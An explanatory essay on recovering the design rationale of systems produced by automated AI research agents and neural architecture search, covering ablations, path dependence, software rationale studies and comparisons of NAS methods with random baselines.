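# Recovering the design rationale of systems produced by automated AI research

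## What is a design rationale, and how does it get lost?

A design rationale is the set of reasons for a design choice, including the alternatives the designer considered and the evidence for preferring the chosen one. Designers and software engineers have tried to record such reasons since at least 1970, with mixed success. The problem has taken a new form in machine learning, where a research agent (a language model that proposes changes, writes code, runs experiments and decides what to keep) can alter a system hundreds of times with nobody watching. The process leaves behind an artifact (an architecture, a training recipe, an optimizer or a piece of code) and whatever logs survive, which together may or may not contain the reasons for the design.

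*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) is a small example. It gives a coding agent a single file to edit, which contains a small language model and its training loop. The agent changes the file, trains the model for five minutes and checks its score on text held back from training. It keeps the change if the score has improved, discards it if not, and then tries another. That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Karpathy's chart of one run, reproduced by Garry's List, shows 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. In one of these improvements the agent halved the batch size, and in another it lowered the starting value of a multiplier from 0.1 to 0.05.

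A commenter in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure pointed out that the last kept improvement in the chart was "random seed 42 -> 137". A seed fixes a run's random choices, and the same design gets different scores with different seeds, so the agent had kept a change that raised the score by luck.

Seed 137 is in the file because the score improved when the agent put it there, and there is no further reason. Anyone in the field can see this because they know what a seed is. The chart shows the same kind of evidence for the 0.05, but there a reader cannot tell whether the agent discovered something or got lucky again.

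Some kept changes come with an explanation. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's account of an agent run on a larger project, describes a repair to the attention layers, the parts of a language model that set how much each word draws on the others by comparing pairs of vectors. Karpathy's code rescaled these vectors to a fixed length but lacked a multiplier afterwards to spread the comparison scores apart, so attention was too diffuse. From this explanation, one can guess that the multiplier would matter much less in systems whose code does not fix the lengths, because training can stretch the vectors by itself.

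### Three answers to "why is this here?"

The question of why a system includes a particular choice can have three kinds of answer, and the seed and the multiplier differ in which of these are available. The selection reason is why the agent or person kept the choice at the time, which is often only that the score rose. The causal contribution is how much the result changes when someone removes or replaces that choice and holds the rest fixed. The mechanism explains why the choice has its effect, well enough to predict when the effect will disappear.

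In a hypothetical run, an agent at step 40 multiplies the output of every layer by a learned number, called the gate, that starts at 0.1. The validation loss, where lower is better, falls from 1.000 to 0.996, and the agent keeps the gate. Fifty steps later, the run ends and an engineer opens the final script.

The engineer can find the selection reason, a gain of 0.004 at step 40, in the log. That answer is true and complete, but the evidence behind it is thin because it comes from one run, with one seed, against the script as it stood at the time.

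To measure the gate's causal contribution, the engineer has to run an ablation, which means deleting the gate from the final script, retraining both versions with several seeds, and comparing the averages. If there is no difference, the 0.004 improvement may have been luck from the start. Or it may have been real at step 40, but the gate became redundant at step 60, when the agent lowered the learning rate (the size of each training update), which had the same effect. To tell which explanation is right, the engineer must repeat the ablation on the script from step 40. If the second is right, the gate is in the design only because the agent happened to try it before the lower learning rate. This is path dependence, in which the final design reflects the order in which changes were tried rather than what the task needs.

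Now suppose instead that deleting the gate reliably worsens the result by 0.004. The engineer knows that the gate matters but not why, and so has little basis for deciding whether to keep it in a model ten times the size. Knowing the mechanism would help. For example, the gate might keep the earliest updates small, so that a high learning rate does not wreck training in the first few hundred steps. If so, the gate should stop mattering when the learning rate starts low and climbs slowly. The engineer can test that prediction and, if it holds, can also say when to leave the gate out.

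Someone can know why a component was selected without knowing its causal contribution, and can know its causal contribution without knowing the mechanism. An engineer who inherits the script without a log can still run the ablation, and so learn what the gate contributes without learning why it was selected. Someone may know from the literature how such gates work but never have measured whether this one does anything. The agent may also have added the gate for a confused reason and been right by accident. In that case, a correct account of how the gate works would be poor evidence of why the agent added it.

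A selection reason alone is a very poor design rationale. For the gate, the only alternative considered is the script without it, and the only evidence is one number. To justify the gate, an engineer would want to know what else could have kept early training stable and why the gate was the better choice.

Recovering a design rationale is different from interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers set by training, compute. A researcher might trace exactly how a network keeps track of an open quotation mark without knowing why it has nine layers and not eight, and the engineer who chose nine for good reasons may not know what any one layer does. Retraining the same design with a new random seed changes all the weights but not the reasons for the design. Interpretability can still help test a rationale that makes a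 claim about mechanism. For example, one can look inside Karpathy's trained model to check whether its attention really was too diffuse.

### How designers and programmers have kept their reasons

The idea of keeping reasons as a record in their own right goes back to Kunz and Rittel's *Issues as Elements of Information Systems* (1970). The system that came out of this paper, IBIS (issue-based information system), was meant for planning and political decisions, according to the abstract that CogNexus reproduces. People using it write down an issue, the alternative positions one could take on it, and the arguments for and against each position. They record new issues in the same way as they come up. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) traces this form to a view of design as argument, "of the designer with himself or with others". An IBIS record would list the invented gate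 as one position on the issue of how to keep early training stable, alongside a lower learning rate and a slower start. The agent's log includes the gate but not the issue or the other positions.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* that design rationale still has no standard definition. Some researchers include the problem, the alternative solutions and the arguments, while others include only a solution and the arguments for and against it. The broader definition is more useful for automated research, because a search or an agent compares alternatives, and an account that omits them cannot explain why one design was chosen over the others.

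*A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) argues that no human designer meets this standard. The people who commission software do not know exactly what they want. Programmers learn many of the relevant facts only while building, and some of those facts invalidate earlier decisions. To save work, they backtrack as little as they can, and this path dependence leaves them with a design that a rational process might not have produced. Designers also bring in favourite ideas, or reuse code from other projects because it is good enough.

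Parnas and Clements advise teams to fake a rational design process by writing the documents it would have produced and revising them after every change as if the change had been part of the original design. They compare this with mathematics, where the published proof is usually very different from the first one found, because readers care whether the theorem is true and not how anyone discovered it. In the terms used above, a faked document deliberately omits the selection reason and keeps the justification. But Parnas and Clements depart from the ideal document by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for both, so that a maintainer years later can find out why they did what they did.

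Faking of this kind is acceptable because the people doing it understand the system. They can tell a good reason from one that is only plausible, and colleagues can question them. If a model kept a change only because of its score and then wrote a tidy justification for it, the document would have the same form but be based on much less understanding.

Most teams never wrote such documents. Jansen and Bosch (2005), in *Software Architecture as a Set of Architectural Design Decisions*, called the result knowledge vaporization, because the decisions are implicit in the finished architecture and knowledge of them is lost. They thought this was partly why software is expensive to change and slowly decays. Van Heesch and Avgeriou, in *A Pattern-based Approach Against Architectural Knowledge Vaporization*, say that architects find documentation tedious and so skip it or do it badly. *The Decision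 View's Role in Software Architecture Practice* (2010) adds that the reasoning is hard to reverse-engineer from the software itself.

### How much can one get back?

Several recent studies have measured which parts of a design rationale survive, and how much of what survives a language model can recover. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) read everything attached to 63 code changes from five popular open-source Java projects: commit messages (the short notes that programmers file with each change), bug reports, discussions, reviews and comments in the code. They found the goal for 61 of the changes and the need, meaning why anyone wanted that goal, for 34. They found alternatives for 9 changes, and only 2 had evidence that the change did what its author intended. These figures are probably higher than is typical,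 because the selection favoured changes whose rationale was likely to be present.

In one example from Sun and colleagues, a commit to OkHttp, a library for web requests, removed support for a network protocol feature. Its message amounts to "Dropping ALPN support". The reason, a concurrency bug in Android 4.4 that crashed programs, appears instead in two bug reports and a code comment, along with workarounds that the developers had discussed. Argus, the tool they built on a language model, searches all these places at once. It found 93.2% of the sentences that express a goal, a need or an alternative, so a model can mostly find reasons that people have written down somewhere. However, only 51.4% of the sentences Argus picked out were correct.

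The result is much worse with the code alone. *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?* (Karan, Dhar and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on 30 decisions that developers had documented elsewhere. The models were given the commit message and the changed lines and asked to write out the decision. Every model scored above 0.81 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 0.847 when given examples. But when one of the researchers read all 60 of Gemini's outputs, many described what had changed and left out why. For one change to the Cassandra database, the model listed three techniques correctly but never mentioned that they were meant to speed up the database's log. Giving the model examples made its outputs shorter but did not supply the missing reasons. The study is small and only one person read the outputs,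 but the paper's explanation is convincing: the commit usually doesn't contain the reason, so a better model would have the same problem. The results also show that a high BERTScore doesn't mean a model has recovered the rationale.

A model can supply a reason that nobody wrote down. Zhou and colleagues gave five older models (GPT-4 was among the strongest) 100 architecture problems, each with the decision that people had reached, and asked for the rationale. The models produced between 63% and 72% of the arguments that human experts had given. Only 27% to 28% of the models' arguments matched an expert's, but raters judged most of the other arguments helpful and very few misleading.

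That is a good result for someone who has to maintain the system, but it is of little use as a history of the design, because a sound argument for a decision is not evidence that anyone made it for that reason. A model that can argue well for a choice could perhaps have argued equally well for the alternative. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and it would be useful to know.

Models recover one kind of missing reason rather well, the dependence of one recorded decision on another. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer, 2026) studies architecture decision records, short documents in which a team records a choice with its context and consequences. An earlier decision counts as a premise of a later one if reversing it would force a review of the later one. For instance, the ninth record for a British government publishing tool describes the decision to store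 every revision of a document in the application's own database. That decision depends on the one in the second record, to have a local datastore at all, but the ninth record never mentions it. Of 58 premises, 16 were unstated. An open model with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8-27B, identified premises with an F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.756, against 0.466 for a method that only matches words. Two language models supplied the reference labels, which is a weakness, though a human annotator mostly agreed with them on which premises were stated. The method would suit a long chain of agent edits, where the change at step 60 may make sense only because of the one at step 40, but it needs a written record of both decisions.

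### What an automated research loop leaves behind

Human programmers can answer questions about their code even if they documented it poorly. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that code review and approval developed on the assumption that an author stays with a change and can explain it later. An agent is not available to explain its changes after its session ends.

What remains depends on the loop and on what its builders chose to log. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, set the loop out formally. A language model reads the current training code *P* and a summary of the history, and proposes a patch *ρ* with a description of it. The program around the model runs the patched code and computes a metric *m*. For a metric where higher is better, it keeps the patch if

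*m*(*P* with *ρ*) − *m*(*P*) > *ε*,

where *ε* is a margin for noise, and otherwise it restores *P*. Then the cycle starts again. That inequality is the whole of the selection reason. The causal contribution of the same patch to the finished code *P*\* would be

*m*(*P*\*) − *m*(*P*\* without *ρ*),

averaged over seeds. The two quantities agree only if luck played no part and no later change interacts with this one. A loop of this kind can run for hundreds of steps without anyone computing the second.

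The selection reason, "the score rose," is also weaker than it looks. He and colleagues ran such loops for 500 steps on four language-model tasks, measuring both the metric the agent was optimizing and performance on tests it never saw. By step 300, gains on the optimized metric were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on the unseen tests. Some gap is natural because the unseen tests cover related but different material. Still, on average, the rise in score overstated the improvement people cared about.

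Loops differ a good deal in what they save. *TraceCoder* (2026) argues that coding agents generally discard the causal history of their code, so a developer who finds a suspect line cannot trace what led to it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), by contrast, treats the whole trajectory as the result, including proposals, edits, measurements, crashes and follow-ups. The table shows how much someone who comes to the artifact later could learn from each kind of record.

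| Record | Selection reason | Causal contribution | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code | No | Yes, if someone removes parts and retrains | Only as material for experiments |
| History of kept changes, with scores | Yes | A rough estimate, for the code as it stood at that step | Hints at most |
| Failed runs | Shows which rivals lost | Comparisons with replacements, often from a single seed | Can show where an effect stops |
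| Written reasoning | The stated motive | No | A hypothesis to test |

Records of failed runs are the easiest for builders to lose and perhaps the ones they would miss most. In Karpathy's chart, 68 of the 83 experiments are failed runs. They correspond to the rejected alternatives that Parnas and Clements insisted on writing down, and that Sun and colleagues found for only 9 of 63 human changes. An automated loop produces these records as a by-product, each with a score. An agent that tried the gate at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 has left a better account of its alternatives than most programmers do. But if the code history contains only the kept changes, that account is lost unless the program writes a separate log. Even a complete log will not explain why the agent tried those three values and no others.

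The agent's written reasoning might fill that gap if it is accurate, which has to be tested by experiment. It also matters which model wrote it. In the set-up of He and colleagues, either the model that proposes a patch also writes one sentence stating the intent, or a separate model writes that sentence afterwards. The two would look alike in a log, but the second is an interpretation by a model that had no part in making the change.

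Automated search over designs is older than language-model agents. Fortune (2026) reported that some of Karpathy's critics thought *autoresearch* had rediscovered part of AutoML, the automated tuning of models and their architectures that Google, Microsoft and others had practised for years. AutoML systems mostly used random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the next change. They could leave behind code, scores and failed runs, but no written reasons. Anyone who wanted to know why a design from neural architecture search, the main historical case, looked the way it did had to work it out from those records.

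## How does neural architecture search arrive at a design?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of a neural network's structure, meaning the operations it applies to its input and the connections between them. Researchers have tried this since the late 1980s, but it became a popular subject only after Zoph and Le's *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of the field, state the problem as

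min over *a* in *A* of *L*ᵥₐₗ(*w*\*(*a*), *a*), where *w*\*(*a*) is the *w* that minimizes *L*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*w*, *a*).

Here *a* is an architecture, *w* is its weights, and *A* is the search space, the set of designs the search can produce. In words, the search trains each candidate on one set of data, measures its loss on a separate validation set, and returns the candidate with the lowest validation loss.

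Fully training every candidate in a large search space would take too much computation. A practical method therefore also needs a search strategy, which is a rule for choosing which designs to try next, and a way of evaluating them. *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey by Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), divides the subject into search space, search strategy and evaluation. The evaluation usually relies on a proxy for full training, such as a short run or a smaller model. Any of the three can explain why an operation is in the final design: people may have put few alternatives in the search space, the strategy may never have tried a better one, or the proxy may have ranked the operation too high.

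### Counting the cells

The best-known searches look for a cell, which is a small graph of operations, rather than a whole network. People then build the network by stacking copies of the cell that have the same structure but different weights. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues adopted this approach in *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) because the best human-designed image networks also repeat one motif many times. It let them search on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, and then stack copies of the winning cell into a larger network for ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

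Dong and Yang (2020), in *NAS-Bench-201*, describe a space that is small enough to count by hand. Their cell has four nodes, each of which holds an intermediate version of the image, and an edge runs from every node to every later one. That makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 edges. Each edge has one of five operations:

- a 3×3 convolution, which computes learned weighted sums over small patches
- a 1×1 convolution, which does the same at single points
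- 3×3 average pooling, which averages each patch
- a skip connection, which passes the data on unchanged
- "zeroize", which in effect deletes the edge

With five options on each of six edges, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

Some architectures in a search space are the same design under two labels. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) gives an example. If a skip connection links the input to the next node, both nodes hold identical data, and a later node can read from either. The two resulting architectures compute the same thing, so no experiment could give a reason for preferring one over the other.

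Dong and Yang trained all the cells and published the scores so that other researchers could test search strategies by looking up the results. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) still uses the scores this way. Most search spaces are far too large for anyone to train every design. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) searched a space of cells in which each of four nodes takes two inputs from the nodes before it and applies one of seven operations to each. There are 1 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 180 ways to pick the inputs and 7⁸ ways to pick the operations, which gives about 10⁹ possible cells. The network uses two kinds of cell, one of which shrinks the image, so the space has about 10¹⁸ designs.

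### A controller that learns from scores

In Zoph and Le's strategy, a second neural network, the controller, generates the architectures. For each layer of an image network, it chooses a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, drawing each value at random with probabilities that depend on the values already drawn. The program then builds the network and trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The reward *R* is the cube of the best validation accuracy from the last five epochs. Cubing widens the gaps between good networks, so accuracies of 90% and 92% become rewards of 0.73 and 0.78.

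The reward changes the controller through a rule called REINFORCE. For a batch of *m* architectures, the program moves the controller's weights in the direction

(1/*m*) Σₖ Σₜ ∇ log *P*(*a*ₜ | earlier choices) · (*R*ₖ − *b*),

where *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in architecture *k* and *b* is a moving average of earlier scores. If an architecture beats the average, all its choices become more likely, and if it falls short, they all become less likely.

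The same factor, *R*ₖ − *b*, multiplies every choice in an architecture, so a useless filter in a good network gets the same credit as the filter that made the network good. The controller can distinguish the two only through further samples in which they appear separately. Suppose it ends up giving a 5×5 filter in layer seven a probability of 0.8. The selection reason is then that networks with this filter tended to score above average when combined with the other choices the controller was making at the time. The 0.8 summarizes past rewards, and an engineer cannot learn from it how much accuracy the filter adds or why.

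Learning more requires altering the finished design. Zoph and Le made two such changes to a network with an error rate of 5.50%. Removing all the skip connections raised the error rate to 7.97%, while connecting every layer to every other raised it only to 5.56%. The first result measures the causal contribution of the skip connections as a group, and the second suggests that the controller's particular pattern of connections hardly mattered.

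### Regularized evolution

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, dispensed with the controller. Their program starts with 100 random architectures, trains them all and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw 25 architectures at random from the population and take the most accurate as the parent.
2. Copy the parent and make one random change, usually replacing one operation with another or reconnecting one input.
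3. Train the copy, measure its accuracy and add it to the population.
4. Remove the oldest member of the population, however good it is.

After training 20,000 models, the program returns the most accurate one. Real and colleagues describe the method as "random search plus selection", since the changes are random and only the choice of parents depends on the scores.

Unusually, the search removes the oldest member of the population instead of the worst. Training is noisy, so some models score well by luck, and if the search removed the worst, a lucky model could stay and produce offspring for the whole run. Removing the oldest means an architecture lasts only if its descendants also score well when the program trains them from scratch. Real and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture and support it with an artificial problem whose only difficulty is noise. Karpathy's keep-or-discard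 loop, which kept seed 137, has no comparable retest.

Evolutionary search leaves a family tree, which is a richer record than a table of probabilities. For any operation in the final cell, we can in principle find the step at which it appeared and compare the scores of parent and child. But the child joins the population whether or not it beats its parent. If a parent scores 92.0% and its child 91.5%, the child can still score highest in a later sample of 25 and pass its change on. So an operation may have survived only because the architecture around it was good enough, and it may even have lowered the score slightly. Each parent–child comparison is also a single noisy run on a design that the search has since changed, much like the 0.004 gain from the gate at step 40.

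### Sharing weights between candidates

Both of these methods train thousands of networks and throw the weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan et al., 2018) introduced ENAS, a method that avoids most of this training. ENAS starts from one large graph that contains every architecture in the search space as a subgraph. Each operation at each position has one set of weights, shared by every candidate that includes the operation.

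ENAS alternates between two kinds of training. For one pass through the training data, it holds the controller fixed, draws architectures from it and updates the shared weights. Then it holds the shared weights fixed and updates the controller for about 2,000 steps, with validation accuracy as the reward for image networks. Because each new candidate uses the shared weights, scoring it takes a moment instead of hours. At the end, the program draws several architectures, scores each on a single batch of validation images, and retrains only the best from scratch. If the validation batch has 128 images, as the training batches did, each image changes accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so chance could easily decide between architectures of similar quality.

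Weight sharing makes the reason for a choice harder to interpret, because the probability a controller assigns to an operation depends on how well it worked with weights that many other architectures had also been adjusting. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) notes that the procedure is not guaranteed to converge, and that sharing keeps any single architecture from reaching its best performance. There may also be a feedback loop, in which the operations the controller draws more often early on get more training for their weights and then score better partly for that reason. This path dependence would not be visible in the final cell.

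Pham and colleagues also altered the cell they found for a language model. When they replaced some of its activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) with two types that the controller had not used, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by up to 8 points from 55.8. Swapping the two types that the controller had used for each other raised perplexity by up to 3 points. These tests are good evidence that the choices matter in that cell, but they do not show how.

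### Blending the operations

DARTS, the method of Liu and colleagues, removes the controller and the random draws. During the search every edge of the cell applies all the candidate operations at once and adds up the results:

*ō*(*x*) = Σₒ *p*ₒ · *o*(*x*), with *p*ₒ = exp(*α*ₒ) / Σₒ′ exp(*α*ₒ′).

The formula for *p*ₒ is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers *α* into positive shares that add up to 1. If a convolution, a skip connection and a pooling operation have *α* values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their shares are about 40%, 33% and 27%. Because the shares vary smoothly, the program can adjust them by gradient descent, the method used to train ordinary weights.

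The program has to learn the *α* values and the weights *w* together, and it does so as a two-level optimization:

min over *α* of *L*ᵥₐₗ(*w*\*(*α*), *α*), where *w*\*(*α*) is the *w* that minimizes *L*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*w*, *α*).

The inner level trains the weights for a given blend, and the outer level looks for the blend whose trained weights do best on validation data. Liu and colleagues tried fitting both on all the data together, and the test error rose from 2.76% to 4.16%, probably because the *α* values overfitted. Solving the inner level exactly would mean complete training after each small change to *α*. DARTS takes one training step instead and uses the gradient

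∇_α *L*ᵥₐₗ(*w* − *ξ*∇_w *L*ₜᵣₐᵢₙ(*w*, *α*), *α*),

where *ξ* is the size of that step. The program updates *α* with this gradient, then updates *w* on training data, and repeats. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) still presents the method in this form.

To turn the blend into an architecture, the program ranks the operations coming into each node of an image cell by their share, leaving out "zero" (no connection). It keeps the two strongest that come from different earlier nodes, deletes the rest, and discards the weights learned during the search. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times with different seeds, gave each resulting cell a short training run, and trained the best one from scratch.

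The recorded reason for choosing a convolution is that it had the largest share of the blend. In the example above, that share was 40%, and the last step discarded the other 60%. The gradients had shown that a little more convolution would help a network that also contained pooling and a skip connection on the same edge, but they had not tested the convolution alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this possible mismatch between the blended network and the final one. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) later showed that an operation with a large share does not necessarily contribute much, and that removing operations one at a time was a better guide to which ones to keep.

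| Strategy | What the record can give as a reason for an operation | Reported search cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's controller | A probability, from the scores of whole networks | 800 GPUs for three to four weeks |
| Regularized evolution | A line of ancestors and their scores | 450 GPUs for about seven days |
| ENAS | A probability, from scores with shared weights | One GPU for less than 16 hours |
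| DARTS | A share in a blend | About four days on one GPU |

Later search methods needed far less time on GPUs, the processors that train most neural networks, though the figures are only roughly comparable because the GPU models differed. The methods that use less GPU time also estimate less directly how well a design performs when trained alone, which is what an engineer would want to know. White and colleagues point out that methods like ENAS and DARTS no longer separate the search strategy from the evaluation.

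None of the records in the table contains an explanation of why an operation helps. A probability of 0.8 or a share of 40% gives no way to predict whether the same operation would help with larger images or a different learning rate.

### What people decided before the search

The researchers' own choices explain much of each design. Zoph and colleagues write that the overall layout of their networks was "manually predetermined", and the controller designed only the cells. They gave it 13 operations to choose from, selected because they were common in the literature. They used five blocks per cell, which gave good results, though they had not searched exhaustively for a better number. Real and colleagues used the same layout and set the number of cells and filters by hand.

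The reasons that people gave for such decisions vary a lot in quality. Dong and Yang used four nodes because a cell needs that many to contain a basic residual block, a successful human design. This is a proper rationale that a reader can check. Liu and colleagues kept two inputs per node to make their cells comparable with earlier ones, a reason that concerns publishing rather than image recognition. Real and colleagues left the parent unchanged in 5% of copies, a value they say was arbitrary and never tuned. White and colleagues write that the effect of many such fixed choices in cell spaces is unclear.

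People also fixed the training recipe and the proxy. Dong and Yang trained every cell for 200 epochs with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so a cell that needed a different schedule would have scored poorly. DARTS searched with a network of 8 cells trained for 50 epochs, but the final network had 20 cells and trained for 600. The search chose operations that helped the small network, and people assumed that those operations would help the large one too.

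Human work also continued after the search ended. The architecture that Zoph and Le's controller produced had an error rate of 4.47% on CIFAR-10, and it reached 3.65% after they added 40 filters to each layer. They had also tuned the learning rate and other training settings after the search. They wrote that the final network "rivals the best human-invented architecture". The best human designs in their comparison had error rates of 3.74% and 3.46%.

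The claims for ImageNet were stronger. Zoph and colleagues reported 82.7% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points above the best published human design, with 28% less computation. An unpublished human design had also reached 82.7%, but with more computation. Real and colleagues then presented AmoebaNet-A as the first evolved image classifier to surpass human designs. It reached 82.8% at a size similar to that of competing models, and 83.9% after they enlarged it until they ran out of memory.

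These advances in accuracy were real, but they came from both the search and the people who set it up and scaled up the result. A comparison with human designs cannot separate the two contributions, and Zoph and colleagues found that random search in their search space did only slightly worse than the controller.

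## Did sophisticated architecture search beat random choice?

Researchers test architecture search against two random baselines with similar names. Random sampling draws one design from the search space and uses it, so its expected score is the average over the whole space. Random search draws many designs, evaluates them and keeps the best. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (Lindauer and Hutter, 2019) recommends comparing every new method with both.

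Suppose half the designs in a space reach 90% accuracy and the other half reach 96%. Random sampling, which picks one design, scores 93% on average. Random search, which keeps the best of ten, finds a 96% design unless all ten come from the worse half, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A trained controller that also reaches 96% beats random sampling by three points but has almost no advantage over random search, so its learning adds little even though the choice of design matters. If every design reached 96%, a single random draw would match the controller, and the scores would give no reason to choose one design over another.

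Random sampling measures the quality of the search space, and random search also measures the value of trying many designs. Only a method that beats random search on the same budget has learned something useful about where the good designs are.

Early papers often compared their search methods with weak random baselines. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random architecture. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 8 random cells for language tasks and the best of 24 for image tasks.

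### Random search with a fair budget

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. They used the DARTS search spaces on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers use to compare small language models.

Their first method saves time by stopping the training of bad designs early. It trains each random design for one epoch, then repeatedly selects the best quarter and gives them four times as much training, up to 300 epochs. The search covered more than 300 language cells in two GPU-days and more than 700 image cells in nine.

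The second method keeps the shared weights of ENAS but removes the controller. Each batch of training data updates the weights of one randomly drawn architecture. The program then uses the shared weights to score random architectures (2,000 for Penn Treebank and 5,000 for CIFAR-10) and keeps the best. Li and Talwalkar ran this four times, retrained each winner from scratch and took the best of the four. This is in effect an ablation of the search strategy, because it keeps the fast evaluation but removes the component that learns which architectures to try.

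Lower is better in every column of the table.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, best seed | CIFAR-10 error, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' random baseline | 59.4 | – | 3.29% |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 | 2.89% | – |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 2.85% | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.71% | 2.85% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.62% | 2.78% |

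Random search with early stopping roughly matched ENAS. Their error rates on CIFAR-10 differed by 0.04 points, or four of the 10,000 test images, and random search's 2.85% came from the best of ten training seeds. On Penn Treebank, Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce ENAS's reported perplexity of 56.3, and Liu and colleagues had earlier got a worse 58.6 when they retrained an ENAS cell with their own code. DARTS still beat random search with early stopping on both benchmarks.

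DARTS has a much smaller lead over random search with shared weights. Random search beat DARTS on Penn Treebank, although a repeat with new seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5. On CIFAR-10, six independent runs of random search averaged 2.92% error. The gradient-based strategy in DARTS therefore seems to reduce error by a little over 0.1 points on images, with no clear benefit on text.

Random search with shared weights did poorly on CIFAR-10 with the settings that DARTS used, which counts in favour of DARTS. The winners of the four random search runs averaged 3.45% error. Li and Talwalkar reduced this to 3.03% by changing the settings, mainly by training longer and using a larger network during the search. The winners in their rerun of DARTS averaged 2.94%. But nobody outside the DARTS team knows how much tuning went into the DARTS settings. On Penn Treebank, a human design beat all the searched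 cells in the comparison, with a perplexity of 54.4.

### What sharing weights does to the ranking

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, used random sampling, which they call random search, as their main baseline. They ran ENAS, DARTS and NAO (a method that learns to predict how well an architecture will do) ten times each with different seeds, and compared the results with single random architectures from the same space, trained in the same way.

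On Penn Treebank, the random cells had an average validation perplexity of 60.13, compared with 59.88 for ENAS, 60.61 for DARTS and 61.99 for NAO. The random cells were the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.65, against 2.54 for DARTS. On CIFAR-10, the random cells averaged 96.44% accuracy and the three methods between 96.62% and 96.86%. Yu and colleagues describe the performance as similar. That is a little too strong, since in their own tests ENAS and NAO were significantly better than random sampling on CIFAR-10, but the gains were less than half a percentage point.

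Results like these could mean that all the designs in the space are about equally good, or that better ones exist and the methods fail to find them. To find out which, Yu and colleagues cut the language cell down to two nodes with four possible operations each, which left 2! × 4² = 32 cells, few enough to train each one ten times. None of the three methods found the best cell in any of its ten runs, and DARTS never found one of the top five.

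Yu and colleagues then used NAS-Bench-101, a published table of scores for 423,624 image cells. The best cell that NAO found in ten runs ranked 19,552nd. A random cell has about a 0.954 chance of being worse than that, so the chance that ten random cells are all worse is 0.954¹⁰ ≈ 0.62. By the same calculation, DARTS has a 0.24 chance of beating ten random cells, and ENAS has a 0.07 chance.

Whether ENAS beats random choice depends on the baseline. Its ten runs averaged 91.83% accuracy, which is better than the 90.93% average for all cells in the search space. But that average includes many very bad cells, and training ten random cells and keeping the best would almost certainly beat ENAS.

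Yu and colleagues traced the problem to weight sharing. They ranked architectures by their scores with shared weights, ranked them again by their scores when trained separately, and compared the two orders with Kendall's tau:

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

A *τ* of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they are unrelated. For the 32 language cells, *τ* averaged −0.004, so ranking with shared weights was no better than chance at picking the better of two cells. For the largest image cells, *τ* was 0.195, meaning about 60% of pairs were in the right order. It rose to 0.441 for the smallest image cells, where fewer architectures have to share the weights.

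When Yu and colleagues replaced the proxy scores with true scores from the table, the ENAS controller's chance of beating ten random draws rose from 0.07 to 0.90, and NAO's rose from 0.62 to 0.92. The ENAS controller was able to learn well, but the proxy scores had contained very little useful information.

In these experiments, a design's score with shared weights was a weak predictor of how well it performed when trained alone. So even if a complete log showed exactly why ENAS selected a cell, that reason would be almost no justification for the design.

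### How good is the average design?

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison with random sampling to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the method's own search space, and trained all sixteen with the method's own recipe. They then computed the relative improvement

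*RI* = 100 × (*A*ₘ − *A*ᵣ) / *A*ᵣ,

where *A*ₘ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and *A*ᵣ that of the random ones. A good search space or training recipe raises both numbers, so what remains is mostly the contribution of the search.

DARTS had an *RI* of 0.32 on CIFAR-10. If the random cells averaged 97.03% accuracy, as they did in a larger sample from the same space, the searched cells would average 97.34%, because 100 × (97.34 − 97.03) / 97.03 = 0.32. The search would then classify 31 more images correctly out of 10,000.

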